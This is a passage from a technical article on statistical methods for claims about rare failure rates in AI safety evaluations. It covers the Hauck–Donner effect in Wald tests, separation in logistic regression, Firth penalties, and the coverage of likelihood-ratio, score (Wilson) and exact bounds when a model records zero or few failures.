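A test's power is its chance of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. Here, power first rises as the model gets safer, then falls sharply. A model that fails once in 100,000 trials would almost never pass, although its true failure rate is a thousand times lower than the threshold. Hauck and Donner found a similar decline in the logistic regression model. Far enough from the null value, power falls to the significance level, so the test rejects a false null hypothesis no more often than a true one. They calculated power from the statistic's large-sample distribution. The table's figures fall below 5% because it uses exact binomial probabilities and counts a sample with no failures as a non-rejection.

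The same fault would appear in a test on the scale of MLCommons' chatbot benchmark, where the expected number of violations at the 0.1% limit is 12. The log-odds Wald test would support a claim of "below 0.1%" after one to six violations but not after zero, while the exact test would support it after zero to six.

At stricter significance levels, the reversal also affects records that contain failures. Suppose a developer makes 50 threshold claims and, to limit the risk of a false one, tests each at the 0.1% level. The statistic must then be −3.09 or lower. With μ0 at 20, a claim would pass with two to five failures but not with one. The exact test would accept the claim with anywhere from zero to seven failures. Yee gives a similar example from Poisson regression, a method for modelling counts. One group has 20 events and the other has 1, 2 or 3. If the analyst rejects equality only when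 the size of the Wald statistic exceeds 3, counts of 2 and 3 lead to rejection but a count of 1 does not.

The Hauck–Donner effect makes p-values too large, so it can keep a developer from establishing a true claim that failures are rarer than a threshold, but it will not lead them to establish a false one. The effect is cautious in this way only when the surprising result is good news. Suppose an ordinary prompt produces harm on 25 of 100 attempts. The 1977 table shows that the Wald test then gives weaker evidence of added danger for an attack that succeeds on 99 of 100 attempts than for one that succeeds on 91. Yee also warns about automatic procedures that choose variables by their Wald p-values. Such a procedure could drop a safeguard from the analysis because the safeguard had eliminated almost every failure.

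### The opposite fault on the probability scale

The same data give a very different answer if the Wald test uses failure rates instead of log-odds. The statistic is then

(x − μ0) / √(x(1 − x/n)).

In the running example, the Wald statistic is −2.32 with 12 failures, −9.82 with three and −19.00 with one. Its magnitude always increases as failures decrease, so the Hauck–Donner effect does not occur. But the standard error shrinks towards zero along with the estimate, so, as with the zero-width interval, a record with no failures can seem to rule out any threshold, however short the record is.

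A record with no failures therefore looks like no evidence on the log-odds scale but conclusive evidence on the probability scale, even though the data, threshold and type of test are the same. Mantel showed that, depending on how the analyst expresses the parameter, a Wald test on the same data can reject every possible null value or none of them.

Statisticians call this dependence on parameterisation. A Wald test approximates the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data at each candidate value) with a parabola centred on the estimate. The more sharply the parabola curves, the smaller the standard error. A change of scale stretches some parts of the log-likelihood curve more than others, so it may be close to a parabola on one scale but not on another.

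When the model has no recorded failures, the log-likelihood doesn't resemble a parabola on either scale. On the log-odds scale, it keeps rising towards a limit as the log-odds falls, so it never peaks. The curve flattens, which corresponds to an infinite standard error. On the probability scale, the maximum is at the boundary, p = 0, where the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The likelihood-ratio test uses the heights of the curve directly, and changing the scale doesn't affect them.

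Changing the scale can avoid the Hauck–Donner effect without making a Wald test reliable when failures are rare. For a Poisson count x, the square root has a nearly constant standard error of 0.5, so the Wald statistic becomes 2(√x − √μ0). It falls steadily as failures become fewer, to a finite −2√μ0 when there are none. But the test would reject the null hypothesis when there are no failures if μ0 is at least 0.68, and a model with exactly 0.68 expected failures would have none 51% of the time.

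### How general is the effect?

According to Yee, Væth studied the effect mainly in one-sample problems in *On the use of Wald's test in exponential families* (1985). An exponential family is a class of probability distributions with a common mathematical form, which includes the binomial, Poisson and normal. Væth advised caution with Wald tests for discrete data because estimates can lie near the boundary of the possible values. He also advised caution in logistic regressions with many explanatory variables, and found that the test can mislead in some continuous families. His results relied on special properties of exponential families and did not extend easily to other distributions.

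Væth and Yee both distinguish the Hauck–Donner effect from the usual large-sample theory, under which the Wald, likelihood-ratio and score tests become equivalent as the number of trials grows. The effect concerns how the Wald statistic changes as the estimate moves away from the null value while the number of trials stays fixed. The large-sample result can therefore be correct and still give little guidance to a tester who has counted one failure.

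Yee's contribution was a check that software can run on a very wide range of fitted models. Write β̂ for the estimated coefficient, β0 for its null value and V for its estimated variance, the square of the standard error. The slope of the Wald statistic as β̂ changes is

(1/√V) × [1 − ½(β̂ − β0) × V′/V],

where V′ is the rate at which V changes with β̂. If the expression in square brackets is negative, the statistic is moving back towards zero as the estimate moves further away, and the Hauck–Donner effect is present.

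For a single failure rate on the log-odds scale, V is 1/(n × p̂(1 − p̂)), and V′/V works out as −(1 − 2p̂). The effect is then present below the threshold when

(log-odds of p0 − log-odds of p̂) × (1 − 2p̂) > 2.

When failures are rare, 1 − 2p̂ is almost 1, so the distance must exceed about 2 for the check to detect the effect, whatever the number of trials, n. A distance of 2 corresponds to dividing the odds by e², or about 7.4, which is the turning point found earlier. In the running example, the distance is 1.91 with three failures and 2.31 with two, so the check detects the effect at two failures but not at three.

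Yee proves that in a two-by-two table, which counts events and non-events in two groups, the Hauck–Donner effect can occur only if the log odds ratio is at least 2 in size, which means the odds are at least 7.4 times as high in one group as in the other. If one rate is known to be exactly 50% and only the other is estimated, the minimum is about 2.40, an odds ratio of 11. Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee the effect, which often starts at a larger log odds ratio. In the 1977 example, the Wald statistic peaks at 91 events in the second group, where the log odds ratio is 3.41, and has begun to fall at 92, where the log odds ratio is 3.54. The effect starts late here because the first group's 25 events contribute a fixed amount to the variance, which slows the growth of the total standard error.

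### Grading the severity

A Wald statistic can level off well before it falls, and it can fall gradually or steeply. Yee therefore used the statistic's first two derivatives to grade the effect as faint, weak, moderate, strong or extreme. The statistic falls only when the grade is moderate or higher. In the 1977 data, there is no effect when the second group has 26 to 40 events, close to the first group's 25. The effect is weak at 3 to 10 events and at 70 to 91, moderate at 2 and at 92 to 97, strong at 1 and 98, and extreme at 99.

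Even when the Hauck–Donner effect is graded as moderate, the Wald p-value can be far too large. In a logistic regression on 67 records from a bird data set, Yee found a moderate effect for one variable. Its Wald statistic was 3.48, which gives a p-value of 0.0005 (he prints 0.005, apparently by mistake). The likelihood-ratio p-value was 0.00000000005, about ten million times smaller.

The journal version, *On the Hauck–Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2022), refers to "at least 5" grades, which Yee has since replaced with a newer diagnostic, *wsdm* (Yee, 2025). According to its documentation, the score is 0 at the centre of the range of possible values and 1 where the statistic starts to fall. Yee advises against using the model as it stands if the score is 1.3 or higher. For a model with a single rate, the score does not depend on the number of trials.

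The function's default settings do not suit threshold claims. The default null value is a log-odds of 0, a failure rate of 50%, and the software's summary leaves out the intercept when it reports the highest score, even though the intercept is the only coefficient in a test of one failure rate. Yee also describes the function as somewhat experimental.

### Comparing the Wald statistic with other statistics

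Yee also shows that, for one-parameter models and large samples, the squared Wald statistic is less than 3/5 of the likelihood-ratio statistic and less than 1/4 of a score statistic when the effect is present. The proof approximates the log-likelihood near the estimate with a cubic. At the point where the Wald statistic stops rising and starts to fall, the cubic term makes the likelihood-ratio statistic 5/3 times the squared Wald statistic.

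The 3/5 ratio is only a rough guide when failures are rare, because the approximation leaves out large terms. The ratio can fall below 3/5 before the effect begins. In the running example, it is already 0.596 with five failures, but the Wald statistic keeps growing until the number falls to three. At the turning point, the ratio is about 0.46. Yee found the opposite error in the 1977 data, which have two parameters and so fall outside the theorem. There, the effect begins at 92 events, but the ratio does not fall below 3/5 until 94.

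The 1/4 ratio applies to Yee's score statistic, which differs from the usual one. The usual score test calculates the standard error at the null value, whereas Yee's proof uses the information (the inverse of the variance) at the estimate. For a single failure rate, his version equals the square of the Wald statistic on the probability scale, which grows without limit as the estimated failure rate approaches zero. With one failure in 2,000 trials and a threshold of 1%, the squared log-odds Wald statistic is 9.0 and Yee's score statistic is 361, a ratio of 0.025. The usual score statistic is 18.2, a ratio of 0.50. A tester who applied the 1/4 rule to the usual score test would conclude that the Hauck–Donner effect was absent, even though the Wald statistic had already started to fall.

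## What happens when a model with almost no failures is compared with another?

Developers often claim that a new model fails less often than the old one, or that a safeguard reduces failures, rather than that the failure rate is below a fixed limit. Analysts usually fit a logistic regression to the trials from both versions and read the Wald p-value for the difference from the table of coefficients. *BIRD-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis code, fits a separate logistic regression for each of nine language models and reports a Wald statistic and p-value for each coefficient.

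Suppose a developer runs 500 trials on each of two models, and the older model has 40 severe failures. The table shows how the comparison changes as the newer model improves.

| Failures in the newer model | Difference in log-odds | Standard error | Wald statistic | Likelihood-ratio statistic (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.68 | 0.39 | 4.27 | 4.94 |
| 4 | 2.38 | 0.53 | 4.50 | 5.96 |
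| 2 | 3.08 | 0.73 | 4.23 | 6.61 |
| 1 | 3.77 | 1.01 | 3.72 | 7.00 |

When the newer model's failures drop from four to one, the evidence that it is safer grows, but the Wald p-value becomes about 30 times larger (0.0002 instead of 0.000007). This is the Hauck–Donner effect again. Both results are still significant at any ordinary level, but the distortion is much worse when the newer model has no failures.

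### None against twelve

Suppose the older model fails in 12 of 500 trials and the newer one in none of 500. The newer model's estimated log-odds is again minus infinity, so the estimated difference is infinite. If the software stops its search when the newer model's fitted failure rate is one in a billion, the difference in log-odds is 17.0, the standard error is about 1,414 and the Wald p-value is 0.99. If the newer model had failed once, the p-value would have been 0.016.

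Other tests on the same counts give strong evidence of a difference. The likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of about 0.00004. The Pearson chi-squared test, which is the score test for this comparison, and Fisher's exact test both give about 0.0005.

*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* gives an example from a survey about trips to a Texas lake. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had also visited it. In R, a widely used statistics program, the fee's coefficient was 15.98, with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst could easily conclude that the fee did not matter. Rainey (2023), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, gives a more extreme case, in which a treatment perfectly predicts 500 successes and 500 failures. The exact p-value is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹, but R's Wald p-value is 0.998.

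The Wald test never rejects when a model has no observed failures, so its power cannot exceed the probability that the model fails at least once. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has no failures in 61% of 500-trial tests. The Wald test can therefore detect its advantage at most 39% of the time, even over a model that fails on half its trials.

### Complete and quasi-complete separation

Statisticians call this pattern separation. SAS's documentation page *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* defines it formally. Let x be the list of explanatory variables for one trial, including a constant, and let b be a list of weights. The data are completely separated if some b makes the weighted sum b′x positive for every trial without a failure and negative for every trial with one, so that the sign of b′x classifies every outcome correctly. Breheny's lecture slides, *Inference*, give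 an example with ten observations in which the outcome is 0 whenever x is −0.34 or lower and 1 whenever x is 0.12 or higher.

In quasi-complete separation, the weighted sum is never on the wrong side of zero, but it equals zero for at least one trial with each outcome. The comparison of 0 with 12 failures is an example. The newer model never failed, while the older model's trials include both outcomes. Safety data will usually show this milder form, because complete separation would require a rule that predicts every failure.

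Either form of separation sends at least one coefficient estimate to infinity. If neither form is present, the data overlap and every estimate is finite. When both models have no failures, the regression cannot estimate the difference between them, and no test can detect one.

### Why evaluation data separate so often

Analysts usually add explanatory variables to the comparison, such as the language of the prompt, its topic or the type of attack, and each variable divides the failures into smaller groups. A model with a true failure rate of 2% averages ten failures in 500 trials and almost never has none. But if the trials are spread evenly over five languages, there is a 51% chance that at least one language has no failures. With ten topics of 50 trials each, the chance that at least one topic has no failures is 99%.

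In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how often language models refer distressed users to professional help. Their 840 prompts cover 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, with five prompts for each combination. With so few prompts, a model can easily give the same response to all five.

Large tests have the same problem when the models are safe. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to carry out unethical workplace requests using software tools. Each model faced 6,480 cases that varied in language, ethical category, social pressure and system prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions, which caused separation, so the regression used only the other 27 models. GPT-5 mini's rate of 0.05% corresponds to three harmful actions. At least two of the five languages must therefore have had no harmful actions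 from GPT-5 mini, so a regression that gave each model its own language effects would also have separation for that model.

Dropping the three models with no failures did not distort the estimated effects of language or system prompt, because the regression fits such a model's data perfectly once that model's coefficient reaches minus infinity, whatever the other coefficients are. But the regression then does not compare these three models, which have the best records, with any other model.

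### How software handles it

Stata does something similar by default. According to *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, it prints a note, deletes the separating variable and the observations that variable predicts perfectly, and fits the rest. In the example of 0 against 12 failures, that would delete the safer model's observations.

SAS keeps the data. After at least eight steps of the search, it declares quasi-complete separation if any observed outcome has a fitted probability of 0.95 or more and a standardised variance exceeds 5,000. SAS describes this check as less foolproof than its check for complete separation. The probability condition is also nearly always met in safety data, because when a model fails on 1% of trials, the fitted probability of the observed outcome is above 0.95 for nearly every trial.

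R's standard regression function gave no warning in the lake example. That paper also reports a refit with a log link, which models the logarithm of the probability instead of the log-odds. In the refit, the fee had an unremarkable coefficient of 0.72 and a standard error of 0.08. R issued warnings during this fit, but it does not store them with the results. A large standard error is therefore a useful clue to separation, but separation can also occur without one. The R packages detectseparation and divoRce use linear programming to search directly for separating weights.

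Yee's check in the R package VGAM applies when a count is small but not zero. Yee found no formula for predicting how small a count must be to trigger the Hauck–Donner effect, even for two groups, so he checks the fitted model instead. Quantargo's *Hauck-Donner Effects*, a copy of the manual page, says that the function hdeff returns TRUE for each coefficient whose Wald statistic has started to fall. In the example with 40 failures in the older model, it would return FALSE for five failures in the newer model and TRUE for four or fewer. When the result is TRUE, the manual recommends a likelihood-ratio or score test. If hdeff is given a two-by-two table directly, every count must be positive, so a model with no failures needs a separation check instead.

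Some analysts delete the variable that causes separation. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased answers and the reasoning that precedes them, did this with a label for reasoning that acknowledges bias, because the label predicted the outcome almost perfectly in part of the data. The remaining coefficients barely changed, which is reassuring, but the study's main regression has no coefficient for one of its best predictors. Rainey and *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* both advise against deleting the variable. This can bias the other estimates because it keeps the observations but leaves out what explains them, whereas removing a clean model also removes its trials.

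### Valid p-values without a prior

Many statisticians respond to separation by adding a penalty or a Bayesian prior to keep the estimate finite. Rainey argues that a test of whether there is any difference needs neither. Under separation, the log-likelihood flattens out, so the Wald test fails. The likelihood-ratio test compares the height of the flat part with that at zero difference, and the score test uses the slope at zero difference. Both quantities remain finite and informative even when the estimate is infinite.

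He tested the argument in 150 simulated settings with 50, 100 or 1,000 observations. At the 5% level, the score test rejected a true null hypothesis about 5% of the time in every setting, while the likelihood-ratio test ranged from about 2.5% to 10%. Both tests gained power as the true effect grew, but the Wald test lost power once the coefficient passed two or three.

*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* reports the statistician Charles Geyer's objection that the likelihood-ratio test takes its p-value from a chi-squared distribution, and the theory behind this assumes a finite estimate. Rainey's simulations answer much of this objection, but it still matters when the total number of failures is very small, as in the table, where one model has no failures in 500 trials and the other has a few.

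| Failures in the other model | Likelihood-ratio p-value | Score p-value | Fisher exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.00004 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Fisher's test takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how likely each split between the models would be if they were equally safe. Three failures would all come from the same model about a quarter of the time, yet that result is significant under the likelihood-ratio test. If both models have a true failure rate of 0.4%, so that each averages two failures, the likelihood-ratio test wrongly finds a difference in about 10% of comparisons, the score test in about 4% and Fisher's test in about 0.5%.

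Rainey recommends reporting the likelihood-ratio test by default, because it had slightly more power in his simulations, and giving the score test in a note. When a developer claims that a new model is safer, avoiding false positives matters more than a slight gain in power, so the score test or an exact test is the better choice if there are only a handful of failures.

Fisher's test is often stricter than necessary because it fixes the total number of failures, which leaves few possible outcomes. An unconditional exact test, such as Barnard's, fixes only the number of trials. It calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme for every failure rate that the two models might share, and uses the largest as the p-value. For 0 against 5 failures, the p-value is about 0.025 if results are ranked by the score statistic, compared with 0.06 from Fisher's test. Exact logistic regression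 extends Fisher's approach to include other explanatory variables. SAS, Stata and R all offer versions, which suit small datasets.

These two-group tests assume that the trials in one group are independent of those in the other. If testers put the same 500 prompts to a model with and without a safeguard, McNemar's exact test is more suitable. It uses only the prompts whose outcomes differ. If 12 prompts produce failures without the safeguard and none do with it, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^12, or about 0.0005.

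A valid p-value does not measure how much safer the newer model is. With twelve failures against none, the odds ratio has a lower limit but no upper limit. Rainey suggests reporting the estimate as infinite, omitting the standard error and replacing the Wald p-value with the likelihood-ratio p-value. Wald p-values are still usable for the coefficients of variables that do not cause separation. In his simulations, these differed from the likelihood-ratio p-values by less than 0.01 on average.

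### Firth's method and its risks

To put a finite number on the difference, analysts often use a method that the statistician David Firth published in 1993. It maximises

ℓ(β) + ½ ln |I(β)|,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, β the coefficients and |I| the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data pin the coefficients down. The second term falls without limit as a coefficient runs to infinity, so the maximum is finite. The result is the same as the most probable value under a particular Bayesian prior, the Jeffreys prior.

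When the only predictor is which of two models produced the trial, Firth's method is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a success to each model's record. If the newer model has 0 failures and the older one has 12, the estimated odds ratio is about 26. A Wald test on that estimate gives a p-value of 0.025, while a penalized likelihood-ratio test gives 0.0002. The Wald statistic is also still smaller when the newer model has no failures (about 2.2) than when it has one (about 2.5), even though having no failures is stronger evidence of a difference.

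A more serious problem appears when the groups differ greatly in size. Suppose a new configuration has no failures in 5 trials and the existing one has 3 in 10,000. With the added halves, the new configuration's estimated failure rate is 0.5 in 6, or 8.3%, compared with 0.035% for the existing one. The Wald p-value is about 0.001, so by this method the configuration with no failures is significantly more dangerous. Rainey cites work by Liam Beiser-McGrath demonstrating such reversals. In Rainey's own simulations, Wald tests with Firth's penalty often rejected a true null hypothesis at least 25% of the time.

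Another common penalty, based on a Cauchy prior, instead rejected the null hypothesis too rarely. The choice of test or penalty can also change results on real data. Rainey reanalysed a study of US governors in which no Democrat opposed an expansion of the Medicaid health programme. The p-value for party was 0.003 with the likelihood-ratio test, 0.009 with the score test, 0.038 with the Cauchy penalty and 0.060 with Firth's. He therefore advises analysts to use penalties to estimate the size of an effect, to choose them to suit the problem and to show how the answer changes under others.

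### Guidance on regression for AI evaluations

Official guidance increasingly favours regression models. NIST demonstrated generalised linear mixed models, a form of regression that treats some effects, such as the difficulty of each question, as draws from a shared distribution. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, notes that these models need more assumptions than simple averages but can estimate performance more precisely. The demonstration used 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, on which wrong answers are common. The announcement contains no advice on zero counts. A mixed model does not solve that problem by itself, because if each AI model has an ordinary fixed coefficient, the estimate for a model with no failures still goes to infinity.

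The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, takes a Bayesian approach. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a software package that pulls the estimates for related tasks towards each other and puts a prior on every coefficient, so the estimates stay finite even when a group has no failures. For tests in which a model tends to pass or fail every attempt at a task, they recommend a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate.

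Luettgau and colleagues' worked examples measure ability, and the priors would need changing for severe failures. The overall log-odds has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability on rates between 12% and 88%. If an analyst applied that prior to a single model with 500 clean trials, the most probable log-odds would correspond to a failure rate of 0.9%, which is higher than the exact upper bound of 0.6% from the same trials. Luettgau and colleagues do advise analysts to state their priors openly and check what those priors imply before fitting.

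Their rule for comparing two models also needs care, because it treats performance as equivalent when the narrower of two credible intervals lies inside the wider one. With a uniform prior, ten trials with no failures give an interval from 0% to about 24%, and 100 failures in 2,000 trials give one from about 4% to 6%. The two models would count as equivalent under this rule, although the first interval is wide only because the test was so short.

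Some evaluators already plan for separation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) checked each combination of benchmark, test condition and question for outcomes that were all 0 or all 1. Where it found separation, it switched to ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. This keeps the estimates finite, but they then depend partly on the size of the penalty.

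### A safer model may still be above the threshold

A significant difference between two models does not show that either model's failure rate is below a threshold. If one model has 40 failures and the other has 4, the better model's estimated rate is 0.8%, but its upper bound is 1.8%, so the data do not support a claim of "below 1%".

Comparing a model with a worse one doesn't strengthen a threshold claim either. A model with no failures in 500 trials has an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate, whether the other model failed 12 times, 40 times or never. The coefficient for the difference between the models contains no information about p0. To claim a rate below 1%, the developer has to test the safer model's own failure count against 1%.

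## Do likelihood-ratio and score tests work at zero, one or two failures?

A tester comparing one model's failure count with a threshold can replace the Wald test with a likelihood-ratio test or a score test. Both are standard, and neither shows the Hauck–Donner effect. But the likelihood-ratio test rejects too easily when a model has no recorded failures, even though it puts results in the right order.

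### How the two tests work

The likelihood-ratio test compares the height of the log-likelihood curve, ℓ, at its peak with its height at the threshold. For x failures in n trials, an estimate p̂ = x/n and a threshold p0, the statistic is

2[ℓ(p̂) − ℓ(p0)] = 2[x ln(p̂/p0) + (n − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p0))].

When failures are rare, the likelihood-ratio statistic is close to 2[μ0 − x + x ln(x/μ0)], where μ0 is the expected count at the threshold. If x is zero, the logarithmic term disappears and the statistic is 2μ0, which is finite. The slope with respect to x is 2 ln(x/μ0), which is negative when x is below μ0, so the statistic grows as x falls from μ0 to zero.

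A one-sided test also depends on which side of the threshold the estimate is on. *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) defines the signed likelihood root as the square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic, with a minus sign if the estimate is below the null value (here, the threshold). In large samples, the root roughly follows a standard normal distribution when the null hypothesis is true, so the 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when the root is −1.645 or lower.

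The score test uses the slope of the log-likelihood at the threshold. If the curve is steep there, the data fit some other rate much better. The slope is (x − np0)/(p0(1 − p0)), and its standard deviation at a true rate of p0 is √(n/(p0(1 − p0))). Dividing one by the other gives

(x − μ0) / √(μ0(1 − p0)).

The score statistic's denominator contains only the number of trials and the threshold, so the tester knows it before the test begins. Each reduction of one failure changes the statistic by the same amount. For a single rate, the score test is the probability-scale Wald test with the standard error computed at the threshold instead of at the estimate.

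The next table applies the tests to the running example of 2,000 trials and a threshold of 1%.

| Failures | Log-odds Wald statistic | Signed likelihood root | Score statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −1.78 | −1.94 | −1.80 |
| 5 | −3.11 | −4.03 | −3.37 |
| 3 | −3.30 | −4.77 | −3.82 |
| 2 | −3.27 | −5.19 | −4.05 |
| 1 | −3.00 | −5.67 | −4.27 |
| 0 | undefined | −6.34 | −4.49 |

The likelihood-ratio and score tests both rank the results in the same order as the exact p-values, but they differ in how strong they make the evidence look. For a record with no failures, the exact p-value is about two in a billion, while the likelihood-ratio test gives about one in ten billion and the score test about three in a million. All three are so small that the difference has no practical effect here, but it matters when the expected count at the threshold is only two or three.

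### From the score test to the Wilson interval

The rates that the score test does not reject form an interval. Its ends are the two values of p that solve

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n.

This is a quadratic equation in p, and its solutions are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The result is the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927. It differs from the Wald interval in estimating the standard error at each candidate limit instead of at the observed proportion, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains.

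With no failures, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), so its width is greater than zero. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) shows that the interval always stays between 0 and 1. After 2,000 trials with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.135%, compared with an exact bound of 0.150%.

Anglin describes the centre of the Wilson interval as the proportion we would get after adding z² imaginary trials, half of them failures. For a one-sided 95% bound, that means 2.7 extra trials with 1.35 failures. When failures are rare, these additions move the centre above the observed rate, which is the centre of the Wald interval.

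Inverting the likelihood-ratio test gives an interval too, but a computer usually has to search for its ends.

### Upper bounds for zero, one and two failures

The table gives each method's one-sided 95% upper bound as an expected number of failures. Dividing the bound by the number of trials, n, gives a failure rate, so a bound of 3.00 in 2,000 trials is a rate of 0.15%.

| Method | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
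|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, probability scale | 0 | 2.64 | 4.33 |
| Wald, log scale | none | 5.18 | 6.40 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.35 | 3.65 | 5.30 |
| Score (Wilson) | 2.71 | 4.48 | 6.04 |
| Exact | 3.00 | 4.74 | 6.30 |

These figures use the Poisson approximation, which suits large tests and rare failures. For 2,000 trials, the binomial figures differ by at most about 0.01. The score bound is x + z²/2 + z√(x + z²/4), where z = 1.645. The likelihood-ratio bound is the value of μ above x at which 2[μ − x + x ln(x/μ)] equals z² (2.71). The exact row gives the Poisson version of the Clopper–Pearson bound. Scholz (2007) derives such bounds for several distributions in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*.

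To check how reliable each bound is, suppose a model's true expected number of failures equals the bound. With a valid 95% method, the chance of seeing as few failures as were observed should be 5%. The actual chances are as follows.

| Method | No failures | One or none | Two or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, probability scale | 100% | 26% | 19% |
| Wald, log scale | no bound | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 26% | 12% | 10% |
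| Score (Wilson) | 6.7% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Exact | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The likelihood-ratio test is much too lenient when there are no failures. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 trials, sees no failures and claims that the failure rate is below 0.07%. The likelihood-ratio test supports the claim at the nominal 5% level, but a model that fails at exactly 0.07% would show no failures in 2,000 trials 25% of the time. Neither the score test nor the exact test supports the claim.

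The score test comes much closer, but it would still support a claim of "below 0.14%" on the same record. A model with a failure rate of 0.14% would produce that record 6.1% of the time, so the exact test would not support the claim. All three tests would support "below 0.15%".

The likelihood-ratio test also improves slowly as the number of failures grows. After ten observed failures, if the true failure rate equals the test's upper bound, the chance of seeing ten or fewer failures is 7.3%. The corresponding chance at the score test's upper bound is 5.6%.

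### Why the error is so large with no failures

The usual 5% cut-off for the likelihood-ratio test comes from the chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. For a one-sided test, the cut-off is 2.71, so the test retains every failure rate whose likelihood is at least e^(−2.71/2), or 26%, of the maximum. When failures are numerous, a rate just at that limit would produce a count as low as the one observed about 5% of the time.

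With no failures, the maximum likelihood is 1, so the likelihood ratio for any failure rate equals the probability of seeing no failures at that rate. The likelihood-ratio test therefore rejects failure rates at which up to 26% of records would have no failures.

The chi-squared approximation assumes that the log-likelihood peaks inside the range of possible rates, but with no failures it peaks at zero, the edge of that range. The approximation also treats the count as nearly continuous, although the count can't fall between zero and one.

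The score test has a milder form of the same problem. At an expected count of 2.71, it uses a normal curve with a mean of 2.71 and a standard deviation of 1.645. That curve has 5% of its area below zero, although a count cannot be negative. A Poisson count with the same mean is zero 6.7% of the time.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, attribute coverage errors to the binomial distribution's whole-number steps and its skewness. The steps matter more for two-sided intervals, but skewness can matter more for one-sided intervals, because no error at the other end offsets it. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) also describes one-sided intervals as harder to construct for this reason. A method with good two-sided coverage may therefore be unsuitable for a threshold claim.

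Replacing the normal curve cannot entirely remove the effect of the steps. *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions* (2014) points out that no interval can have exactly 95% coverage at every rate unless it adds artificial randomness. Without that randomness, a method's coverage either falls below 95% at some rates or never falls below 95% but is often above it.

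### Published checks on the likelihood-ratio interval

Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, compared 55 interval methods and measured the errors at each end separately. They let the true rate vary slightly between experiments to smooth out the jumps caused by whole-number counts. The unmodified likelihood-ratio interval had a high spike in one-sided error at about 2.3 expected events.

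The error rate spikes just above 1.92 expected failures, which is the likelihood-ratio upper limit after zero failures at the two-sided 95% level. A model with a rate just above that limit would have no failures, and so be wrongly placed below it, about 15% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. Averaging over nearby rates lowers the peak and shifts it to the right.

Gillibert and colleagues also tried using the Clopper–Pearson limit when the count is zero and the likelihood-ratio limits otherwise. The remaining bias was mild on their averaged measure. But the bounds for one and two failures stay the same, and their one-sided errors can still be as high as 12% and 10%, respectively, at the nominal 5% level.

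They illustrate the differences with a medical study in which one of 225 low-risk patients had a serious complication. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 1.3% with the Wald method, 1.9% with the likelihood ratio, 2.4% with Clopper–Pearson, 2.5% with Wilson and 3.1% with the log-odds Wald method. A complication rate of 2% is therefore outside the likelihood-ratio interval but inside the exact Clopper–Pearson interval.

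### How well does the Wilson interval cover low rates?

Evaluators often recommend the Wilson interval for small AI tests. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide, and Arawjo makes it the default in evalstats for a single pass rate. *FRCI* (2026), a paper on a statistical software package, also favors the score interval for a Poisson mean. The evidence for good average coverage is strong. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, with samples of 20, the mean coverage of 95% intervals was 95.3% for Wilson and 85.1% for Wald. But an average over all rates can hide poor coverage at the low rates that matter for severe failures.

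In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2021) calculated coverage for rates from one in ten down to one in a million. With ten trials and a rate of 10%, or one expected event, coverage was 93.0% for the two-sided 95% Wilson interval, 65.0% for the Wald interval and 98.7% for Clopper–Pearson. At a rate of one in a million, with between 7.5 and 14 expected events, Wilson coverage ranged from 93.7% to 96.4%, while Wald coverage fell as low as 89.2%.

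They argue that the methods perform similarly once the analyst also requires a margin of error no more than half the true rate, which takes about 16 expected events. The argument is reasonable for estimating the rate itself, but a threshold claim needs only a low enough upper bound. One failure in 2,000 trials gives a Wilson margin of error 2.7 times the estimated rate, which is far too wide by their standard, but it still rules out a rate of 1%.

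Brown and colleagues found that the Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply at rates very close to 0% and 100%. In a large test, the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval after one failure is 0.18 expected failures. A model with a true expected count just under 0.18 has at least one failure 16% of the time, and the whole interval then lies above the true rate, so coverage is only 84%.

This error is in the less dangerous direction for a safety claim, because it makes the model look worse than it is. Brown and colleagues' modified Wilson interval, as Gillibert and colleagues describe it, uses a Poisson-based lower limit when there are only a few events. This removes the drops but doesn't change the upper limit, which the safety claim depends on.

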